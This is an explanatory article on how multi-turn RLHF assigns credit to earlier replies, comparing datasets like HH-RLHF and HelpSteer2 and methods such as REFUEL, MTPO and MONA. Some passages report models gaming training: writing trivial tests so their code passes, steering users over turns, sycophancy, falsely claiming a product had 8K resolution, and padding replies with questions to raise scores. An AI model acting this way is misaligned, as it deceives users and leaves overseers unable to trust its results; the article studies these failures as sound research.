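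Instructions can shift raters toward either reading. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to compute partial return or regret in the van game, and each group's preferences moved toward the model it had learned. The partial return training still had an effect when people then judged a different game, but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect that both computing regret and learning a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

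This suggests that Anthropic's advice to think about the rest of the conversation and HelpSteer2's clause on clarifying questions made raters look ahead somewhat more, but that looking ahead is the harder habit to instill. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters who see only the next reply struggle to judge the value of a clarifying question, and so favor complete answers that assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request. They propose that the rater answer the question and read the model's next reply before judging. In the dinner example, the rater would then compare the menu with peanuts to a finished safe menu instead of to a question. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

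A rater who looks ahead can still be wrong about what comes next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) criticize the regret model for assuming that people's beliefs about the world are correct. In their alternative, a person adds the rewards so far to the value they expect to follow, whether or not that expectation is accurate.

Suppose the follow-up to the menu is worth 4 if a guest has an allergy and 9 if nobody does. A worker who puts the probability of an allergy at p expects 7 + 9 − 5p points from the menu and 14 from the question, so the menu has the higher expected score if p is below 40%. A worker with no reason to suspect an allergy could think carefully about the future and still choose the menu. The menu could be the right label on average, since Q covers all the users who might send the same request, and most of them may have no allergic guests.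 But a score of 4 makes an allergic reaction only a minor nuisance. If it were worth −31, the menu would have the higher expected score only if p were below 5%.

The forecast also depends on the assistant. If a weak assistant would follow the question with a poor menu worth 5, the question leads to a total of 10 and the peanut menu is the better opening. A worker who knows this would give a label that is correct for that assistant but wrong for a better one. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that an estimate of a reply's value becomes biased as training changes the policy that continues the conversation. This matters for HH-RLHF because many of its judgments concern Anthropic's early models. A worker who had learned that the assistant made poor use of users' answers had good reason to mark down its questions.

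### From single replies to whole conversations

If labels do approximate differences in Q, training on separate contexts can improve whole conversations. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows how. Let J be a policy's average total over a conversation. Then

J(new) − J(old) = average of [ Adv(s₁, y₁) + Adv(s₂, y₂) + … ]

where the advantages are those of the old policy, and the average is over conversations that the new policy has. If the new policy picks replies with a positive advantage in every context it reaches, the whole conversation gets better. Shani and colleagues prove a version of this for preferences between complete conversations.

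The condition about contexts matters when a new policy reaches contexts that the old one never did. In one example, the old policy always opens with the peanut menu, continues with reply A and scores 11 in total. If it ever asked about allergies, it would follow up with the incomplete safe menu, which scores 6. The question itself scores 5, so its Q under the old policy is 5 + 6 = 11 and its advantage is zero. After the question, the complete safe menu has an advantage of 9 − 6 = 3. A new policy that asks the question and then gives the complete menu scores 14. The whole three-point gain comes after the question, in a context the old policy never reached, so data collected with the old policy would have no comparisons there.

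Gao and colleagues include this requirement as a coverage condition in the guarantee for their multi-turn method. For every context, they divide how often the target policy reaches it by how often the training conversations do, and this ratio must have an upper limit. The same condition applies to replies. If the target policy asks about allergies in half of its conversations and the training policy does so in 1%, the ratio is 50 for the question and 50 for the contexts that follow it. The error term grows with the square root of the two ratios' product, so it is 50 times as large as it would be if the two policies matched perfectly. If the training policy never asks, both ratios are infinite and there is no guarantee.

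The contexts in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer come from other models and stay fixed, so a new model trained on them may learn good replies to conversation histories that it would rarely produce itself. One method reduces this problem by using on-policy contexts, which are histories whose assistant replies come from the model being trained.

Foresighted labels also make it easy to go wrong when training over several turns. If the reward model's score for each reply already includes the value of later replies, adding up the scores counts that later value twice. In the example, the question would score 14 and the safe menu 9, for a total of 23, although the conversation is worth 14. A second and third clarifying question might each score well because of the answer they lead to, so a policy that maximizes the sum could keep asking questions instead of answering.

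In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a small example to prove that treating people's ratings as rewards can lead to the worst possible result. An agent can earn a large reward only by passing through a state where it loses one point, and after collecting the reward it has to wait a long time for another chance. People who look ahead rate that state highly because of where it leads. An agent that treats their ratings as rewards stays there forever, losing a point at every step. The researchers designed the example to be sensitive to this error, so it doesn't show how often chat training would go wrong.

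Knox and colleagues show that exact advantages would avoid the trap. The best reply in any context has an Adv* of zero, so asking extra questions can't raise the total. But a reward model trained on comparisons may not score the best reply at zero, because the labels don't determine the term that depends only on the context. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, learned scores sometimes gave a loop of actions a positive total, and an agent that maximized the sum would repeat the loop forever. Scores from final-turn comparisons are much safer for choosing one reply at a time than for summing across turns.

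### What turn-by-turn judgments add

HH-RLHF has a judgment at nearly every assistant turn of a conversation, while HelpSteer2 has judgments only at the end. For the short dinner, the two datasets could include these comparisons:

| Comparison | HH-RLHF, if the worker picks the menu | HelpSteer2, one user message | HelpSteer2, several turns, with the menu as filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu or the question | Yes | Yes | No |
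| Reply A or reply B, after the menu | Yes | No | Yes |
| The complete or incomplete safe menu, after the question | No | No | No |

Both datasets have labels on opening turns, but HH-RLHF also has a series of judgments along one path. These extra judgments of early turns are useful only to the extent that the workers looked ahead. If they did so well, each row gives information about the advantage of one reply, and these advantages add up to the improvement in the whole conversation. If they judged only immediate quality, the extra rows train the model to open with whatever reply looks best on its own.

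HH-RLHF workers could probably predict how a reply would affect the rest of the conversation better than HelpSteer2's annotators could. They knew what they wanted from the conversation and how they would react if the assistant asked a question. Their choice also affected them directly, because they had to continue the conversation from the reply they picked. A HelpSteer2 annotator reads a stranger's old ChatGPT messages, has to guess what that person wanted and how they would react, and never sees what happens after the final reply.

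The later messages in HH-RLHF also provide a partial check on the worker's forecast. A researcher who links the dinner rows can see that the menu ran into trouble on Saturday, which is evidence about V after the menu that no single comparison could provide. But it covers only the chosen branch. Shani and colleagues raise this objection to single-turn preferences in general, because such preferences compare decisions along one conversational path without comparing that path with others.

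In the harmlessness half, where workers continued from the reply they picked as more harmful, foresight could distort the labels. A worker planning the next attack might pick a mildly harmful reply that sets up that attack over a more harmful one that doesn't. The dataset would then label the more harmful reply "chosen". No published estimate shows how often this happened, but the risk makes looking ahead desirable only when the rater and the user of the final model want the same thing.

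### The case for judging one turn at a time

Judging single replies takes less work than judging two complete conversations. The rater reads one history and two replies, and nobody has to write or simulate the remaining turns. It also avoids the random variation those turns add. Suppose the question is three points better on average, but chance typically moves a conversation's total by four points. The difference between two finished conversations then varies by about 5.7 points, and it takes around 32 pairs to estimate the average difference with a standard error of one point. A direct judgment of the two replies doesn't have this noise, but it does have the rater's errors. If all raters underestimate the risk of allergies, collecting more labels won't correct that.

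There is also a safety argument. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on multi-step reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward over several steps in a way its designers wouldn't want. For example, an early action might make a later evaluation easier to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the early action for the later success. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The forecast lets the model learn long-term plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

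In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate, better tests. With the same rewards but no credit passed back from the code to the tests, it earned less reward in training and wrote better code. However, the forecast used to score a step must not depend on observed outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step of a loan-approval task by letting a frozen model finish it, the reward hacking returned.

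Training on foresighted final-turn comparisons has much the same structure, and the researchers name a single turn of dialogue as a natural step. In a chat, this approach would remove the reward for steering a user over several turns, for example by lowering the user's expectations early so that a mediocre final reply earns a high rating. This is an inference, since none of their experiments involved conversations with users. Their method gives each step its own approval, whereas a HelpSteer filler reply gets none, so it also supports judging every turn separately rather than only the last.

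Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also note that it can reduce performance, because a model won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. In early 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for far more capable ones.

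Hacks within one reply are a serious problem for foresighted labels, because a reply can change the forecast the rater uses to judge it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated shoppers who rate an assistant before finding out whether their purchase meets their needs. As training on these ratings progressed, satisfaction rose while the benefit to the shoppers fell. One trained model falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. In the main experiment, the average benefit ended below zero, so shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing.

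Liang and colleagues want raters to see a simulated outcome before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacks. They would keep forecasts and use other methods against deception within a single reply. For ordinary advice about shopping or cooking, false claims seem the more pressing danger, and one-turn training does nothing to prevent them. The case for forecasts is stronger when a model can carry out plans that its overseers wouldn't recognize.

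Shani and colleagues question whether a rater can judge single replies at all because, they argue, a reply's quality can change dramatically depending on what comes later. When a user's request lacks necessary details, a rater can't easily tell whether to prefer a direct answer or a question without seeing the user's response and what the assistant does with it. They expect labels on intermediate turns to introduce harmful biases, and they prefer to compare complete conversations.

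In their other example, a seller's high opening price looks like a mistake but turns out to be part of a strategy for getting a better deal. This supports their point that a reply can be hard to judge in isolation. But the strategy works by steering the customer over several turns, and one-turn training might discourage that kind of behavior. Rewarding whole conversations would give the allergy question the credit it deserves, but it would also reward the seller's opening price.

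## What experiments found when training reached beyond the last reply

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to give earlier replies credit, and in most experiments the resulting models held better conversations. The gains are often modest, though, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulated users and AI judges. The work responds to a weakness in general-purpose RLHF, which often did little to improve scores on multi-turn benchmarks and sometimes lowered them, according to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction.

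Gao and colleagues ran the most informative of the early experiments to test REFUEL, their multi-turn training method. Three changes separate REFUEL from ordinary training on a recorded last reply:

- The current policy writes the two replies that training compares, so the replies are fresh.
- The policy also writes the earlier assistant replies, so the contexts are on-policy.
- Training compares replies at every turn and judges them by how the conversation ends.

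Gao and colleagues also trained versions with only some of these changes, which gives a rough idea of what each one contributes.

### How REFUEL assigns credit

This method has the policy continue a conversation from two different replies at a random assistant turn. Both versions run to the same length, between one and five exchanges. A reward model then scores them, and the method attributes the difference in final reward to the two replies.

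Let s be the shared context, y and y′ the two replies, and R and R′ the final rewards. The loss for the pair is

( (1/η) · [ log( π(y | s) / πₜ(y | s) ) − log( π(y′ | s) / πₜ(y′ | s) ) ] − (R − R′) )²

where πₜ is the policy that wrote both conversations, π is the updated policy, and η sets the size of the update. The loss is zero when the log-odds of y over y′ have risen by η times the difference in reward.

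In the short version of the dinner example, the conversation that opens with the peanut menu scores 11 at best, and the one that opens with the allergy question scores 14. Suppose the policy asks the question 12% of the time and otherwise proposes the menu. With η at 0.5, a perfect fit to this 3-point difference multiplies the odds of the question by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, so its probability rises to about 38%.

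A single pair can be misleading. If the policy follows the question with the safe menu that lacks a dessert, that conversation also ends at 11 and the question gets no credit. But minimizing the squared error moves the policy toward the average difference over many pairs, which is the difference in Q between the two replies.

### Covariate shift

The main argument for on-policy contexts is that they reduce covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model receives in training and in use. In use, a chat model continues conversations that contain its own earlier replies. If it trains on recorded contexts, it learns to continue conversations that contain another assistant's replies.

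A policy that starts asking about allergies, for example, has not been trained on the answers if the recorded assistant never asked. The mismatch can also grow with each turn, because an odd reply creates an odd context, which makes another odd reply more likely. Gao and colleagues compare this to a known problem in imitation learning, where a system that copies an expert can drift into situations the expert never faced.

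### The test with a simulated user

The first test used prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset with many reasoning tasks. Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulated the user. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the starting model's on 500 test prompts, at each of five turns.

Gao and colleagues applied the partial changes to three training methods. Besides DPO, they used RLOO, which compares a reply's reward with those of other replies to the same context, and REBEL, the single-turn method on which they built REFUEL. A reward model labeled or scored all the replies, so the test says nothing directly about human labels. The table gives average win rates against the starting model, in percent:

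| Contexts | Replies compared | Turns trained | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | Last | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Recorded | Fresh | Last | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| On-policy | Fresh | Last | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Recorded | Fresh | Any | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| On-policy | Fresh | Any | – | – | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

For REBEL, fresh replies added 4.8 points, on-policy contexts added 2.7 and training at every turn added 2.4. On-policy contexts helped all three methods (DPO, REBEL and RLOO), but fresh replies helped only DPO and REBEL. Training at every turn helped even on recorded contexts, and it helped RLOO more than on-policy contexts did.

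The change in win rates over a conversation fits covariate shift. The fully recorded version of REBEL fell from 51.6% at the first turn to 42.2% at the fifth, while REFUEL rose from 55.2% to 58.6%. At the fourth and fifth turns, REFUEL had a higher win rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was still better on average. In sample conversations, Gao and colleagues noticed that REFUEL built on its earlier answers, whereas the other models tended to redo calculations from scratch.

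An individual step of two or three points is weak evidence by itself, because with 500 conversations a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging over five turns reduces this error, but by less than five independent tests would. The ten-point gap between REFUEL and fully recorded training is large enough to be convincing.

The versions also trained on different mixes of conversation lengths. Single-exchange conversations made up 77% of the examples for fully recorded training, 54% for fresh replies on recorded contexts, and 20% for on-policy contexts. Some of the gain from on-policy contexts may therefore come from training more on longer conversations.

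REFUEL and last-turn training with on-policy contexts used nearly the same mix, so comparing them is cleaner. REFUEL did better by four to five points at the third and fourth turns, but by less than one at the fifth. Even a tie at the fifth turn would be interesting. Because REFUEL picks a turn at random within each conversation, only about 4% of its comparisons should concern a fifth reply, against 20% for last-turn training.

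The simulated user was also limited, because its prompt told the 70-billion-parameter model to pretend to be the user and state the question it would ask next. A user who always asks a question is poorly suited to answering the assistant's questions, such as one about allergies. The setup probably favors good answers over good questions, so it may understate what credit for early turns could achieve with real people.

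### The test on Anthropic's conversations

Gao and colleagues also tested their method on conversations from HH-RLHF, this time with scripted users. They took the human messages from each recorded conversation and used them in the original order, whatever the assistant wrote. They ran the same kind of test on UltraInteract. GPT-4 again compared 500 conversations with the starting model's:

| Training | HH-RLHF, RLOO | HH-RLHF, REBEL | UltraInteract, RLOO | UltraInteract, REBEL |
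|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, recorded contexts | 74.5 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Last turn, on-policy contexts | 75.0 | 80.2 | 70.2 | 73.4 |
| Any turn, recorded contexts | 76.2 | 78.6 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | – | 82.8 | – | 79.6 |

On HH-RLHF, most of the improvement came without multi-turn training. Training on newly generated last replies to recorded contexts won 79.6% of comparisons, and the rest of REFUEL's method added 3.2 points. For REBEL, extending training to earlier turns on recorded contexts didn't help. These differences are again close to the sampling error, which is about 1.8 points for a single win rate near 80%.

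The UltraInteract result for recorded contexts is much harder to dismiss, because training at any turn cut the win rate to about a third with both methods, far below last-turn training. The cause is unclear, since the same approach helped with a simulated user and did little harm on HH-RLHF. The result does show that spreading credit over more turns can make performance much worse if the contexts and the user's messages don't fit the policy.

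There are two reasons to expect small differences on HH-RLHF. First, about 31% of its conversations in this experiment had only one exchange, so they had no earlier replies to train on. Second, a scripted user can't answer the model's questions, so the test can't fairly reward a reply for drawing out useful information, though it can measure how well a model copes with its own earlier replies.

### When recorded contexts are enough

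Later work suggests that the harm from old contexts depends on the task. *COBALT* trains a model to write code by giving it partial conversations from a fixed reference model and rewarding only the next attempt. Its results were competitive with those published for methods that generate new multi-turn conversations throughout training. It took about 17 seconds per example on four GPUs, while one of those methods took an estimated 27 seconds on eight, so *COBALT* used roughly a third of the GPU time. These figures come from separate papers and exclude the compute used to collect the partial conversations.

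Coding with test feedback is a favorable case because, as described earlier, a policy can recover from a bad reply in one step. When an early reply does lasting damage, a policy needs to learn both to avoid the bad context and to recover from it.

*DRIFT* (2026) trained every model on math problems and then let it make several attempts at each test question. Single-turn training came close to multi-turn training on math benchmarks, mainly by improving the first answer. It gained little on other subjects because the model hadn't learned to use the feedback that an answer was wrong. A test that a model can pass with a good first reply is therefore a poor measure of how it handles the rest of the conversation.

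### Feedback on whole conversations

REFUEL takes its reward from an existing reward model. Shani and colleagues instead changed the feedback from comparisons of single replies to comparisons of complete conversations.

In the main task, a teacher explains a topic to a student who learns best in a particular way, such as through class discussion. The teacher doesn't know this at the start, and finding out early helps later in the lesson. Google's Gemini Ultra generated the training dialogues, and small T5 models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters were trained to play both roles. AI judges supplied the preferences.

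The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- A judge compares two replies at one turn, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation.
- The program continues the conversation from each of the two replies, and a judge compares the endings. The resulting label applies to the replies.
- A judge compares two complete conversations, and training distributes the credit over all their turns.

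With the same RLHF algorithm, the model trained on complete conversations won about 60% of comparisons against the model trained on directly judged replies, and 59% against the one trained on simulated endings. Each comparison used 1,600 conversations, and each method was trained three times. The best method, MTPO-τ, won 65% and 63% against the same two models, but it also replaces the scalar reward model with a model of preferences, so the difference in feedback doesn't explain its whole margin.

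Using simulated endings didn't improve single-turn training in this experiment. The model trained on them won 48.5% of comparisons against the model trained on direct judgments. Shani and colleagues suspect the cause is the bias mentioned earlier, which builds up as the policy changes. REFUEL reduces this bias by generating new conversations in each round.

The measured advantage of whole-conversation feedback depends on the opponent and the judge. Against the starting model, training on directly judged replies won 84% of the time, while training on whole-conversation feedback won 79%. When Gemini Ultra compared the two methods directly, whole-conversation feedback won 55% of the time with the smaller T5 model and 82% with the larger one. The judges in these tests compared complete conversations. That is reasonable for a teaching task, but it favored the multi-turn methods, which had trained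 on the same kind of comparison.

In a second task, a car dealer tried to sell at a high price. MTPO, trained on comparisons of recorded conversations, earned an average reward of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 earned by standard reinforcement learning trained on the actual prices. This task had no single-turn baseline, so the result shows only that comparisons of whole conversations can provide enough information for training.

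### Labels from the next turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested their proposal to look ahead only as far as the assistant's next reply. They used short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. For example, users who ask about football may mean different sports.

For each question, a model wrote six candidate clarifying questions. Simulated users with different interpretations answered them, and another model gave each user a final answer. The best clarifying question was the one that led the most users to the answer they expected. The researchers then trained with DPO on these labels and compared the result with DPO on labels from Starling, a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Answer quality is an F1 score, which combines how many answers were correct with how many of the expected answers the system found:

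| Starting model | Before DPO | Single-turn reward model | Simulated next turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

With all three models, the improvement over the single-turn reward model was 4.4 to 5.6 points. But the simulated labels also use the known correct answers, which were not available to Starling, so the improvement may not come from future turns alone. Another variant also used future turns and correct answers, but ranked questions by how likely they made those answers. It did worse than Starling with Llama 2, so using future turns isn't enough if the outcome measure is poor.

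The systems in this table always asked a clarifying question, so the results show that the labels helped models choose better questions. Deciding whether to ask was harder. A Llama 2 model trained to decide this agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions, though it was better at recognizing when a direct answer would be correct. For the dinner planner, the table's results suggest that simulated futures could teach a model to ask about allergies instead of favorite colors. Simulated futures would be less reliable for teaching it when to skip the question.

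*Iterative Policy Optimization* uses records of real outcomes instead of simulated futures. A company deploys a model, logs complete conversations, and trains a network to estimate Q by predicting the final result from each reply and its context. The company then uses this network as the reward model in ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning and deploys the improved policy to collect new data. In the dinner example, logged conversations with an early allergy question would have better endings, so the network would learn to score such questions higher.

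This method puts the greedy reading of final-turn labels into practice, using measured outcomes instead of a rater's forecast. Over several rounds in six negotiation tasks, it outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn baselines. A language model also played the other side in those negotiations, so the experiments simulated deployment. The method also depends on variety in the logs. If the deployed model almost always opens with a menu, the network has little data for estimating the value of an opening question.

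### Credit for each turn

By 2026, researchers had begun to measure directly what turn-level credit adds to a reward for the whole conversation. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *EIBench*, training models to handle emotional conversations such as comforting a user or rebuilding trust after a mistake. A simulated user tracks how upset it is and how willing it is to engage. Its final state determines the score, where zero means no change and 100 means a realistic success.

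Their training method starts with GRPO, which gives every turn in a conversation the same credit based on the final score. It then adds a correction for each turn:

credit for a turn = credit for the conversation + 15 · (change at that turn − average change per turn)

Suppose the user's state changes by 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01 over three turns. The average is 0.01, so the corrections are 0.45, −0.45 and 0. These add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the total for the conversation.

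Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored −22.4 before training, −4.9 after training with the final score alone, and +22.4 after training with turn-level credit. When Zhu and colleagues did not subtract the average, it reached only +10.0, so extra feedback at each turn helped much less when it also changed the conversation's total credit.

The gain also appeared with a simulator that wasn't used in training. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead of Qwen3-Max, the same model improved from −23.7 to +16.6. People ranked 15 existing models in much the same order as the training simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.82. That supports the benchmark, but the ranking didn't include the newly trained models, so it isn't direct evidence that people would prefer them.

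The turn-level correction in *EIBench* rewards immediate change. In the dinner conversation, the user likes the menu, so the menu would get a positive correction. When the allergy comes up two replies later, only the final score could count against the menu. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) similarly credits the assistant's preceding messages according to the user's next reaction, and combines this with the result of the whole task. Reactions take little effort to collect because they already occur in the conversation, but they don't reveal problems the user hasn't noticed yet.

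In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to give emotional support to a simulated user. To capture delayed effects, they based each reply's credit on both the immediate improvement after it and the total improvement from that reply to the end of the conversation. On their main benchmark, Qwen3-32B scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 with a single reward per conversation and 84.2 with the combined credit. A different algorithm that used only the immediate improvements reached 78.3. All the training results are averages over three runs that differed little, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

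*MICA* judges a reply by comparing its later total with those of replies at the same turn in other conversations. This is fair at the first turn, where every conversation has the same context, but it can mislead at later turns, where contexts may differ. In the short dinner example, reply A is worth 4 after the peanut menu, and the incomplete safe menu is worth 6 after the allergy question. This comparison favors the incomplete menu, although reply A is the best option in its context and the incomplete menu is not the best in its own.

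*RTPO* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. Once conversations have diverged, a difference in outcome combines the effect of the current reply with the effects of everything before it. Comparing replies from a shared context, as HH-RLHF and REFUEL do, avoids the problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues consider such comparisons impractical in long dialogues because the number of branches grows exponentially. Two replies at each of five turns would require 32 endings. REFUEL avoids this growth by branching only once per conversation, but each pair then gives information about only one turn.

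### Reward models for whole conversations

All of these methods need a score for what happened in the conversation. A reward model trained on final-turn comparisons is a doubtful source for that score, because its scores aren't comparable across different conversation histories.

In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply preference pairs that differ over several turns. They started with about 73,000 pairs, most of them either single-turn or different only in the last turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro then continued some of the conversations in two versions, playing both user and assistant for up to five more turns. In the version labeled "rejected", a hidden change to each user request made the assistant's reply worse. This produced another 31,000 pairs. Because the earlier replies in these pairs also differ, they no longer cancel, and the reward model can learn to score them.

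To test the result, Li and colleagues used reward models to choose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. They began with 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraInteract. Gemini's judgments favored the conversations guided by the new reward model over those guided by one trained only on the original pairs, and the gap generally widened with more candidates. Each comparison ran twice, the second time with the order reversed, to limit position bias, which is common in AI judges.

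However, Gemini wrote the extra training data, played the user in the test and judged the outcome. The new reward model was also trained on over 40% more pairs than the baseline. Adding 31,000 final-turn pairs written by Gemini to the baseline's training data would show how much of the gain comes from contrasts over several turns.

Better credit assignment also doesn't correct a reward model's mistaken preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) used the same reward model to train policies on single replies and on whole conversations, where the reward was the average score of all the policy's replies. In both cases the policy learned to get high scores without being more helpful, partly through the same tricks, such as asking several questions in a single reply. For example, a dinner planner trained this way might ask about allergies,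 the budget, the tablecloth and the music before suggesting any food.
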